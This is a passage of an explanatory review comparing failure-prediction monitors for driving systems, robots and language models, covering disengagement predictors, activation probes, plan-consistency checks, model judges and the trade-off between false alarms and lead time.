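These figures are averages over all the moments tested in the clips. Kuhn also tested two methods that do not learn from failures. One measured the disagreement between the car's steering and that of a separate network, and the other the disagreement among five such networks. In an earlier round of tests, these methods reached AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.64, against 0.85 for the vehicle-state model. This supports training on recorded failures, although Kuhn had to rebuild both methods and had less data for the steering network than its original developers had.

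In the best-known result, the camera and state models together predicted failures seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy. TUM announced this figure without the false-alarm rate, which the paper gives as 20%. "Accuracy" here probably means the share of disengagements that the predictor caught, since Kuhn's thesis reports results at a particular lead time that way. According to the thesis, the predictor caught over 86% of disengagements when it used all three models, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. Seven seconds was the longest warning the test could measure, because the clips lasted ten seconds and the predictor needed three seconds of data.

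Half of the test clips ended in a disengagement, so guessing would have been right half the time. On the road, disengagements are much rarer. Suppose a car drives for 100 hours and disengages once an hour. That makes 36,000 ten-second stretches, of which 100 end in a disengagement. With 86% of disengagements caught and a false-alarm rate of 15%, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
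|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement follows | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| No disengagement | 5,385 | 30,515 | 35,900 |

Only 86 of the 5,471 warnings, or 1.6%, would come before a disengagement. The predictor would classify about 85% of stretches correctly, compared with about 99.7% for a device that never gave a warning. In practice, false alarms would often come in long runs because neighbouring moments are similar, but the warning would still be on for about nine minutes of every hour.

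The scores would also need correcting before anyone could use them as probabilities. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of disengagement in the balanced clips, the same score means a chance of about 2.4% when only one stretch in 360 ends in a disengagement.

It is also unclear whether the predictor recognises developing problems or mostly difficult places. The cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in the ordinary clips. The vehicle-state model tended to miss disengagements at high speed and raise false alarms in slow, uneventful driving, so Kuhn concluded that it relied on low speed as a sign of failure. A fairer test would compare disengagements with uneventful drives through the same junctions at similar speeds. Kuhn also notes that some causes of disengagement, such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road, may be impossible to predict.

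Disengagements are imperfect labels too. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have managed, so the predictor learns to anticipate drivers' worries. When the car's own safety system triggers the disengagement, the predictor learns to anticipate that system's interventions. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving software, therefore sorts disengagements by cause before learning from them. It correctly identified 92.5% of 2,400 frames from "casual" disengagements, meaning those that did not reflect a real software failure. Similar sorting could give failure predictors cleaner labels.

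### Predicting where the error will be

A single score for the whole scene can alert a driver, but a robot can plan around an error only if the prediction includes a location. Kuhn's thesis describes how to predict error locations in semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Kuhn trained a segmentation network on about 16,000 street images, recorded its mistakes on another 16,000, and trained a second output branch to predict which pixels would be mislabeled. The new branch used the segmentation network's activations, so it was a self-monitor.

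The segmentation network labelled 94% of pixels correctly, so a random predictor of its errors would score about 0.06 on the area under the precision–recall curve. Kuhn's predictor scored 0.44. An ensemble of five segmentation networks, which treats disagreement as a sign of error, scored 0.41. Running one network ten times with random parts switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout, scored 0.37. Averaging Kuhn's predictor with the ensemble raised the score to 0.48. Kuhn's predictor beat the ensemble at finding errors on cars (0.45 against 0.36) but did worse on pedestrians (0.55 against 0.64).

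For a robot, it also matters whether the error is a false obstacle or a missed one. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) predicted both types of error for a wheeled robot that detected obstacles with two cameras. A depth sensor supplied the correct answers during training. For each point on a grid in front of the robot, the researchers checked whether the cameras and the sensor agreed on whether the ground was clear. They cut out the matching image patch and labelled it as a false obstacle, a missed obstacle, a correct detection or correctly clear ground.

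The robot travelled more than 1.4 kilometres and produced about 6 million patches. The predictor also estimated its own uncertainty by processing each patch 20 times with random parts of the network switched off. When it gave no answer for the most uncertain 30% of patches, its accuracy rose from about 90% to over 96%. Rabiee and Biswas grouped the predicted errors and found that the two main causes were reflections and the dark edges at the bottom of walls. Only a few robots in a fleet would need the expensive sensor, because the others could use the same trained predictor.

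*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* uses predicted errors to change a robot's route. One network finds image patches where the depth estimate is likely to be wrong. A second network uses those patches to predict whether the robot will get through, fail catastrophically, as in a collision, or fail in a way that a person could fix.

This division helps with the shortage of failure data because depth errors are common and a sensor can label them automatically, while collisions are rare and expensive to collect. The researchers also trained a single network to predict navigation failures directly from whole images. It did about as well in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one.

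The planner represents the building or town as a network of places joined by paths, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. Suppose one path takes 60 seconds and has a 20% chance of leaving the robot stuck for another 300 seconds. Its expected time is 60 + 0.2 × 300, or 120 seconds. A 90-second path with a 1% chance of the same problem has an expected time of 93 seconds, so the robot takes that path.

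Each trip updates the probability of failure. If p is the probability predicted from the latest images, the planner calculates

l_new = log(p / (1 − p)) + l_old − l_start

where l is the log odds of failure, meaning the logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. With a starting probability of 1%, one prediction of 30% raises the estimate to 30%, and another raises it to about 95%. The estimate rises so fast because the formula treats each trip as independent evidence. That may be too generous, since a predictor that misjudges a shiny wall once will probably misjudge it again.

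The researchers compared their planner with one that learned only from places where the robot had already failed. On a real robot, the new planner completed all 11 tasks in a maze and all 20 on a large office floor, while the older one completed 73% and 80%. In simulation, the new planner completed 97 of 100 tasks and the older one completed 83. The new planner could often avoid a dangerous path on its first visit, while the older one had to fail there first. The real-robot tests were small, but they measured whether the robot finished its tasks, which matters more than how accurate its warnings were.

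### Successors in 2026

In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to three driving networks in a simulator. They recorded collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route, and labelled the two seconds before each one. Their predictor uses each network's internal representations of other road users, the car's own motion and the road. It is much simpler than the Munich predictor because it only adds up weighted activations and combines the totals into one score.

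The AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.87. Liang and colleagues also reported results at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is stricter than the Munich study's rate but would still mean about three minutes of false warnings per hour of safe driving. At that rate, the predictor caught 50% to 73% of the failures, depending on the driving network, an average of about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before they happened.

These results are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the warning thresholds using the test routes. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, as a real car would require, the share of failures caught for one driving network fell from 50% to 44%.

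Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, returned to a definition of failure close to that of Hecker and colleagues. They counted a planned path as a failure if it was, on average, more than two metres from the path a human had driven. A predictor using only the car's state, its navigation command and its planned path reached an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.87 for one using the driving network's internal state. The comparison favours the first predictor, because the researchers also used the planned path to decide whether the network had failed.

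## Does looking inside a system work better than watching it from outside?

The best predictor tested by Advani and colleagues did not use the driving network's internal state, and the drone's image-based predictor outperformed the depth software's own variance. Much of the newer work on robots is based on the opposite expectation, that a network's activations show signs of trouble before its behaviour does. Studies that compare the two kinds of monitor have reached conflicting results, partly because they differed in which monitors were trained on recorded failures and partly because the researchers counted different things as an early warning.

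### Signals from inside

The cheapest signal is softmax confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A monitor can then use one minus the highest probability, here 0.33, as its failure score. These probabilities are the network's own estimate of its reliability, so researchers often group them with the inside signals. But a network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

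Corbière and colleagues tried to correct this in 2019 with a trained confidence head, a small network attached to a classifier that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true answer. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, and the picture shows a dog. The softmax confidence is 0.6, but the head's training target is 0.3. In use, the true answer is unknown, so the head estimates this probability from the classifier's activations.

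Kuhn used disagreement among ensemble members or dropout samples to find segmentation errors. Similarly, in robots, the control model generates several possible movements for the same camera image, and the monitor measures how much they vary. A monitor can also use attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and raise an alarm when a map looks unlike those from normal driving.

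Activations themselves can feed a probe, as in *SAFE*, or a distance measure. Seligmann and colleagues use the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the current list of activations, μ is the average list in the training data and Σ describes how the activations usually vary together. With a single activation that averages 5 and has a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 gives d² = 9. If the standard deviation were 6, the same value would give only 1.

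It is unclear which layers a monitor should use. Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor to detect objects missed by networks that find objects in laser scans. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) reports that it worked better with earlier layers than with the final one. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that later layers, 20 to 31, were generally the most useful in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 32 layers. The good layers differed by only about three percentage points, and averaging all the layers did as well as using the best one, with a balanced accuracy of 85.2% on familiar tasks and 83.4% on new ones.

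### Signals from outside

An autoencoder's failure score is its reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the pixels of the original image and the rebuilt one. *DeepGuard* (2021) applies this score to driving.

Other monitors check whether different sources agree. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one that compares the edges in a camera image with those in a depth map and a map of object types, both computed from the image. If an attacker has manipulated the image, the edges may no longer line up.

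Rule checks need no learning. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a monitor that compares a robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so the monitor intervenes if anything is closer. The rule is simple to verify, but a laser alone can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, so a car that used the rule would have to brake hard for both.

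For robots, the commanded movements are the most convenient outside signal. *ActProbe* reduces them to two numbers. The first measures how much successive plans differ where they overlap. If the old plan put the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres and the new one puts it at 10, 13 and 17, the squared differences are 0, 1 and 9, and their average is 3.3. The second measures the overall size of the commanded movements, because oversized corrections often precede a failure. A small network takes both numbers over time as input, along with the elapsed time and a description of the task.

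Researchers can also use a second model as a judge. They show a video of the robot to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and ask whether the task is going well. In tests described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, these judges raised fewer false alarms with video than with single images. One task was to close a box. A judge that had not seen the open box at the start could not identify the lids, so it declared failure once the time limit had passed.

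Some monitors use both kinds of signal. FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines the spread of sampled movements with a novelty score computed from the robot model's internal summary of what it observes. One network keeps fixed random weights, and a second learns to copy its output on normal data. The novelty score is the mismatch between their outputs, which is larger on unfamiliar data. FIPER adds up the scores over a short period because robots can often cope with something briefly unfamiliar.

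Both surveys use "external" for any monitor that runs separately from the network, even one that uses the network's activations, so their external monitors include many self-monitors.

### Driving simulators and image classifiers

SelfOracle, presented by Stocco and colleagues in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), is the best-known outside monitor for simulated driving. It uses an autoencoder trained on normal driving, and it could detect signs of trouble up to about six seconds before the car misbehaved. The researchers advise caution about this figure because their test tracks introduced bad conditions gradually, so early images already showed a mild version of the later problem. SelfOracle was more accurate and more efficient than DeepRoad, but DeepRoad also checks only the input images, so the comparison doesn't show whether signals from inside the system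 work better.

Later tests favoured monitors that look inside the system. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues reported that ThirdEye, which uses the driving network's attention maps, outperformed earlier failure predictors. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates from ensembles and dropout did better than autoencoders and attention maps. None of these monitors was trained on failures, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, the tests used small driving networks and simulated roads.

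A simple internal signal can work better than a more elaborate one. Jaeger and colleagues (2023) tested many failure detectors for image classifiers, including trained confidence heads, on ordinary test images and several kinds of altered or novel ones. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall. Many of the newer methods had looked better because their developers had tested them on only one kind of failure.

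Softmax confidence works less well for robots. *SAFE* tested it on two robot models that produce movements as a series of discrete symbols, each with a probability. On tasks new to the detector, the best score based on these probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.54 for OpenVLA and 0.69 for the other model, compared with 0.73 and 0.80 for a simple probe of the activations. One likely reason is that the probability of a small movement is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed.

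### Robot studies with different winners

*SAFE* and *ActProbe* got opposite results when comparing the same two kinds of monitor. Both tested a SAFE probe, which learned from successful and failed runs, against STAC-Single, which checks successive plans and did not learn from runs. On new tasks in the *SAFE* experiments, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.80 and the plan check 0.74, over the three settings in which both could run. In the *ActProbe* experiments, the probe averaged 0.64 and the plan check 0.68, also over three settings. The full ActProbe detector, which trained on failures, averaged 0.74.

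*ActProbe* attributes the probe's poor result to overfitting. Activations mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the robot, so a probe may learn what failure looks like in one kitchen and not recognise it in another. In the paper's tests, the SAFE probe did about as well as ActProbe on familiar tasks but fell 9 percentage points behind on new ones, although both had trained on the same 50 runs per task.

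The two experiments also differ in that *SAFE* scored nearly whole runs, while *ActProbe* scored only the first quarter of each. Run length can distort such scores. In LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks used in both studies, a successful run stops when the robot finishes, while a failed one continues to the time limit, so length alone would separate the two perfectly. *SAFE* dealt with this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. In the *ActProbe* test, the first quarter of a long failed run may contain more steps than the first quarter of a short successful one, so part of the detector's score could come from the number of steps. The SAFE probe in that test adds up its scores over time and could benefit in the same way.

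*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* used a stricter test in November 2026. A vision-language model marked when the mistake in each failed run first became apparent, and an alarm counted only if it came by then. The researchers measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, a measure on which random alarms would score at most 20%. Their method, VLA-TuG, is a probe trained only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, because later activations reflect the failure itself rather than what leads to it.

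The table gives averages over the study's five simulated settings. STAC is the original version of the plan check, which samples several plans at each step.

| Monitor | What it reads | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | Activations | 70% | 44% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE probe (LSTM version) | Activations | 68% | 40% | 0.07 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance to past successes and failures | Activations | 72% | 28% | 0.41 ms |
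| STAC | Sampled plans | 26% | 26% | 21.3 ms |
| ActProbe | Commanded movements | 23% | 21% | 0.15 ms |

This reverses the result in *ActProbe*. The SAFE probe beat ActProbe in every simulated setting with new tasks, and ActProbe was close to chance. But the table supports the overfitting explanation in *ActProbe*, since every monitor that used activations lost much of its advantage on new tasks, and the simple distance measure lost the most.

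In each of the three studies, the researchers' own method performed best overall. They may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, and the studies used different robot models. The third study's comparison of SAFE and ActProbe is somewhat more neutral because its researchers designed neither, although their own method belongs to the same family as SAFE. On present evidence, probes have a clear advantage on familiar tasks when they can learn from plenty of failures, but their advantage on new tasks is uncertain.

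Seligmann and colleagues offer a fairer comparison of the signals, because neither of their two checks uses failure data. Averaged over six real tasks and two robot models, the outside check, based on successive plans, scored 0.89 on the area under the precision–recall curve, while the inside check, based on the distance between activations, scored 0.82. Activations did better when the robot kept repeating the same failed action, and plans did better when the robot moved jerkily. Since the outside signal was slightly more accurate when neither check learned from failures, the result suggests that much of the probes' success depends on their training data.

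All of these methods do much worse on real robots facing new tasks. *SAFE* reports that no detector scored an AUROC above 0.64 in that setting, and VLA-TuG caught only 26% of failures in time by the measure in the table. *ActProbe* moved its detector from simulation to a humanoid robot without retraining it, and the detector judged 11 of 24 runs correctly. The SAFE probe judged 5 correctly and the plan check 1, while random guessing would average 12.

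### Lead time and false alarms

A warning is useful only if someone can still prevent the failure. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured when OpenVLA could no longer recover from a failing run. They saved the state of the simulator at intervals during each failed run, restarted the robot several times from each saved state, and estimated how often it could still succeed. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which this estimate stayed at or below 10%. They then trained a probe on successful and failed runs and tested it on 95 other runs.

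| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Runs lasted at most 520 steps, so the warnings could come very early. But at the middle threshold, the probe failed to flag nearly half of the failures while they could still be prevented, and it interrupted a quarter of the successful runs. Its AUROC before the point of no return was 0.71.

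Even this modest result may depend little on the robot model's own processing. The activations came from the start of the network, where the model has done little more than encode the image. OpenVLA's success rate also varied widely between tasks, from 12% with two moka pots to 80% with a book, so a probe could score above chance just by recognising the task. A monitor that used only the camera images might have done as well, but Rogers and colleagues did not test one.

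In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the robot's view with a black rectangle, which cut its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. In the failed runs, a probe distinguished the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.97. An outside check, which measured how much the robot's movements changed when the image shifted slightly, scored 0.50.

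Despite its high score, the probe gave frequent warnings, averaging 3.3 separate warnings per run when the threshold was set so that 5% of steps in runs with normal images would exceed it. It had trained on the same tasks and starting positions used in the test. Its AUROC fell to 0.69 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may have recognised the altered image or the starting position.

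Many monitors that researchers describe as predicting failures mostly detect failures that have already begun. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) broke activations down into features they could name, such as "gripper closing next". For one simulated robot model, a monitor using the named features caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor using all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. Half of the first monitor's alarms came within 10 steps after the failure began, while half of the second's came within 25 steps.

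Ahmed and colleagues also tested a timer that raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. Its alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for the named features. The activations therefore contained information beyond elapsed time, although a timer is a weak example of an outside monitor.

Named features could also help explain a failure. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, someone watching cannot tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. The features can in principle distinguish these cases, but the written explanations were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

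Limits on false alarms are also hard to keep on new tasks. VLA-TuG uses both successful and failed runs to choose its threshold, so it can limit both missed failures and false alarms. It gives no threshold when the data cannot support the requested limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits. In the remaining experiments, the false-alarm limit always held on familiar tasks but held on new tasks in only 40% to 86% of them. A standard method that used only successful runs always gave a threshold, but false alarms on new tasks stayed within the limit in at most 21% of experiments.

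### What each kind costs

The robot probes need little extra computing power because the robot model has to compute the activations anyway, although Schotschneider and colleagues say that monitors of internal activations often need a lot. VLA-TuG adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 54-millisecond computation, and *SAFE* also reports adding less than 1 millisecond. Storing old activations and comparing each new one with them takes far more time and memory. One version in the VLA-TuG study needed 3 gigabytes of memory and 13 milliseconds per step.

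Outside monitors range from ones that add almost no computation to ones that are very slow. ActProbe needs only the movements that the robot has already planned. Methods that sample several plans need extra computation from the robot's model. In *SAFE*, generating ten plans instead of one took 1.5 times as long for one model and 2.2 times as long for another, and the original version of STAC used 256 plans. A vision-language judge requires another large model, which makes it hard to use at every step.

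The larger drawback of an inside monitor is that it needs access to the model's activations, which a company that buys a closed robot model may not have. A probe trained on one model also generally does not work on another, because the same activation values mean different things in each. Movements are easier to compare across models. Without retraining, an ActProbe detector built for one robot model reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.70 on another, which is weak but above chance. The activation check by Seligmann and colleagues needs no examples of failure, but it needs the data used to adapt the robot model and about an hour of preparation.

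### Does combining them help?

Two monitors are usually combined by raising an alarm when either one does. Suppose each catches 80% of failures and interrupts 5% of successful runs. If their mistakes are independent, the pair catches 96% of failures and interrupts almost 10% of successful runs. The second monitor adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first.

Real monitors fall in between. In one *ActProbe* experiment, the detector caught most of the failures that the SAFE probe and FIPER's novelty score caught, plus some they missed, so adding either would have helped little. The two checks that Seligmann and colleagues combined differed more. On the real tasks, the combination averaged 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the activation check and 0.89 for the plan check, but it avoided the worst results of each. In simulation, it also warned earlier than either check alone for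 one of the two robot models. Running both checks added only 1% to 2% to the computing time.

Both of those checks can miss a robot that does the wrong thing, such as stopping halfway or ignoring its instructions, if its activations look normal and its plans agree. A vision-language model that is given the video and the task has a better chance of catching these failures, so Sentinel, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines one with a plan check. In the test with the box, Sentinel caught every failure, but its false alarm rate rose to 13%.

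It is harder to say how well such judges work elsewhere, because most tests involve one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. *FailBench* (2026) addresses this by comparing thirteen failure detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen sources. Directing the judge to the part of the recording that decided the outcome improved detection. A judge meant to warn of failure has to work without that part, because it has not happened yet.

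## Do a language model's internal states reveal that it is about to be wrong?

A language model's internal states often reveal that it is about to be wrong, but much of the same information is available from the question, the answer or another model. Researchers have trained probes on language models' activations to look for signs of error that are not in the text.

A monitor can only forecast errors before the model answers, but during or after the answer it can also judge what the model has written. Forecasting saves more computation, because the system can send a hard question to a stronger model without first generating a bad answer. Judging is usually easier, because some mistakes, such as an error in the third line of a calculation, don't exist yet when the question arrives.

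Research on both goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), that paper found that larger models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues also trained several models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question.

### Forecasts before the answer

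In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) examined what models learn from this kind of training. They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models chose an option without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could measure a model's accuracy on a single question as the probability it gave to the correct option.

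They then attached a probe to the last layer of each model and trained it together with a small set of extra weights inside the model. Training minimised the mean squared error

L = (1/N) Σ (c_i − a_i)²

where N is the number of training questions, c_i is the forecast for question i and a_i is the original model's accuracy on it. If the accuracy is 0.2, a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.49 to the sum, while a forecast of 0.3 adds only 0.01. With the extra weights switched on, the model could no longer answer questions. A working system would have to run it twice, once to forecast and once to answer.

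A model could do well on such a test just by learning which topics it is good at. To limit this, the researchers put all the questions on each topic in either the training set or the test set. The training set held about 90% of the questions, and some topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, appeared only in the test set.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its expected accuracy as a number. These statements had a correlation of 0.04 with the true accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After training, the probe's forecasts had a correlation of 0.73 with the true accuracy. Because the first forecasts came from the models' words and the second from a probe, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from training.

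The more interesting result is what the trained forecasts followed. On the medical test questions, the forecasts of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong. Yax and colleagues define it as one minus normalised entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Grimmett and colleagues used:

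C = 1 − H / log M, with H = −Σ p_j log p_j

where M is the number of options, p_j is the probability the model gives to option j, and H is the entropy before normalisation. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives a wrong one 97% and the other three 1% each. Then H is 0.168, log 4 is 1.386, and the consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88.

| Probabilities for the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
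|---|---|---|
| 97% for the right option, 1% for each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% for a wrong option, 1% for each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% for each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A forecast based on consistency cannot separate the first two rows. For example, on the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were close to its accuracy when it usually chose the right option, but far too high on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong one. It never forecast an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

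On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplication, while the training set included easy addition, easy subtraction and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic made forecasts about science or medicine, those forecasts followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across individual questions, forecasts also tended to be closer to consistency the less a question resembled its nearest training questions, though with a lot of scatter.

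A model can use its consistency on any question, because consistency does not depend on the truth. To forecast accuracy, it has to learn from a record of its successes and failures, as an outside observer could. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, its forecasts still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The network computes the output probabilities only at the end, so the probe was not just copying them.

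Forecasts of this kind should work well as a warning that a model is undecided, but on an unfamiliar topic they are likely to miss the errors the model makes with confidence.

Forecasting also seems to get harder when a model reasons before it answers. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations from just before the first word of output. When they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from low to high, its success rate on mathematics problems rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still held some information that the simple probe missed.

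On problems from American school mathematics contests, probes of the model's activations predicted difficulty for students (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Some of this gap may be noise, because the researchers estimated gpt-oss-20b's success rate from only five attempts per problem. But a probe that seems to forecast a model's errors may partly be detecting questions that people find hard.

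### Judging an answer under way or finished

Researchers can easily mistake judging an answer the model has already written for predicting whether it will be wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, initially tested a probe on everything a small model had written before its final-answer line, and described this as prediction before the answer. A later check of 1,557 answers to logic questions found that 56% had stated the correct conclusion before that line.

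Kirin then used only the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and left out responses that had already stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. But on a second set of questions, combining those probabilities with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the activations did.

A fairer test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, so it detected something besides difficulty. But the test had only 73 pairs, all from one kind of logic puzzle and one model with 2.6 billion parameters. Kirin trained another language model to read the same 48 tokens, and it predicted success about as well as the probe. Much of the early evidence that an answer would be wrong was therefore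 visible in the text.

The mechanism in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, called Gnosis, is a more elaborate judge. It uses the last layer's activations for every token in the question and the answer. It also uses the attention maps, which show how much the model drew on each earlier token when it processed a later one. Gnosis works in three steps:

1. It compresses the activations to a fixed number of positions, such as 192, and each attention map to a fixed grid, such as 256 by 256. Its own computation therefore does not grow with the length of the answer.
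2. One small network looks for patterns in the sequence of activations. Another summarises each attention map, for example by how widely the attention is spread, and combines the summaries across layers.
3. A final network merges the two results into a probability that the answer is correct.

Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. To train it, the researchers had each model answer about 14,000 mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, and labelled the answers automatically by comparing them with known solutions. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest model, generating the data and training Gnosis cost about $25 in computing.

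Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics answered by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The best reward model, a separate network with 8 billion parameters trained to score the quality of answers, reached 0.90. Gnosis took 25 milliseconds per answer, whether the length limit was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. The reward model took 930 milliseconds with the lower limit and 2,465 with the higher one, because it had to process the whole answer itself.

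The accuracy comparison is uneven in the same way as the drone's, because Gnosis had trained on thousands of right and wrong answers from the model it was judging and the reward model had not. On academic questions, which Gnosis had not trained on, its lead was slightly smaller, at 0.80 against 0.76. A comparison with a trained probe of the final answer token is more informative about the design. Gnosis scored 0.95 to the probe's 0.86 on mathematics and 0.87 to 0.71 on trivia, so the activations and attention from the rest of the answer seem to matter. The researchers left out responses with no valid final answer, so these figures don't measure how well Gnosis detects that kind of failure.

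Gnosis was trained only on complete answers, but after seeing 40% of a mathematics solution, it did as well as the reward model and the simpler probe did with the whole solution. Kirin's check is a reason for caution, because the model may have stated its answer by that point, and Gnosis would then be evaluating an existing answer rather than forecasting an error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model used as an outside judge of whether each answer was correct, sometimes did better than Gnosis. On gpt-oss-20b's answers, Gemini had a higher AUROC for mathematics (0.92 against 0.85) and academic questions (0.78 against 0.75), but a lower one for trivia (0.74 against 0.83). It also did better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's trivia answers (0.90 against 0.87). Gemini has an advantage when it can work out or recall the right answer itself, while Gnosis has no separate source of knowledge.

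### Is the signal private to the model?

People usually know their own doubts better than others do. A language model would have a similar advantage if its internal state contained information about its errors that nobody could get from the question, the answer or another model. A probe's high AUROC at predicting errors is not evidence of this, because the probe may be using information that is available elsewhere.

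Gnosis provides one reason for doubt. The researchers used the version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, without retraining, to judge answers from a related model with 4 billion parameters. It scored almost as well as a version trained on the larger model: 0.93 against 0.96 on mathematics, 0.86 against 0.89 on trivia, and 0.81 against 0.82 on academic questions. The transfer worked best between models that wrote their answers in a similar style.

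*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* interprets this as evidence that errors leave a similar internal pattern in models of different sizes. A simpler possibility is that Gnosis was acting as an external monitor. Gnosis takes activations of a fixed size, so the small model probably had to reread the larger model's answers. If so, Gnosis did nearly as well without any access to the larger model's internal state.

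*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model has private knowledge that helps it predict its own success better than another model can. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were both trained to predict, from a question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B's 78.2%. The comparison is weak evidence because Llama3-70B answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well as either model.

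When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers more accurately than Llama3-70B did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter, an explanation consistent with Gemini's success as an outside judge.

A general predictor, a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on the records of eight models, reached an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama3.1-8B's answers, compared with 0.86 for a predictor trained only on that model's record. For Gemma3-27B, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. The general predictor had about eight times as many training examples, but most came from other models. Models evidently have enough mistakes in common that one model's record helps predict another's mistakes.

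Shared mistakes can also hide information about a model's success that only its own activations contain. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations or from those of another model that had processed the same question. Over whole test sets, probes trained on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detected one model's success would usually be right about the other's.

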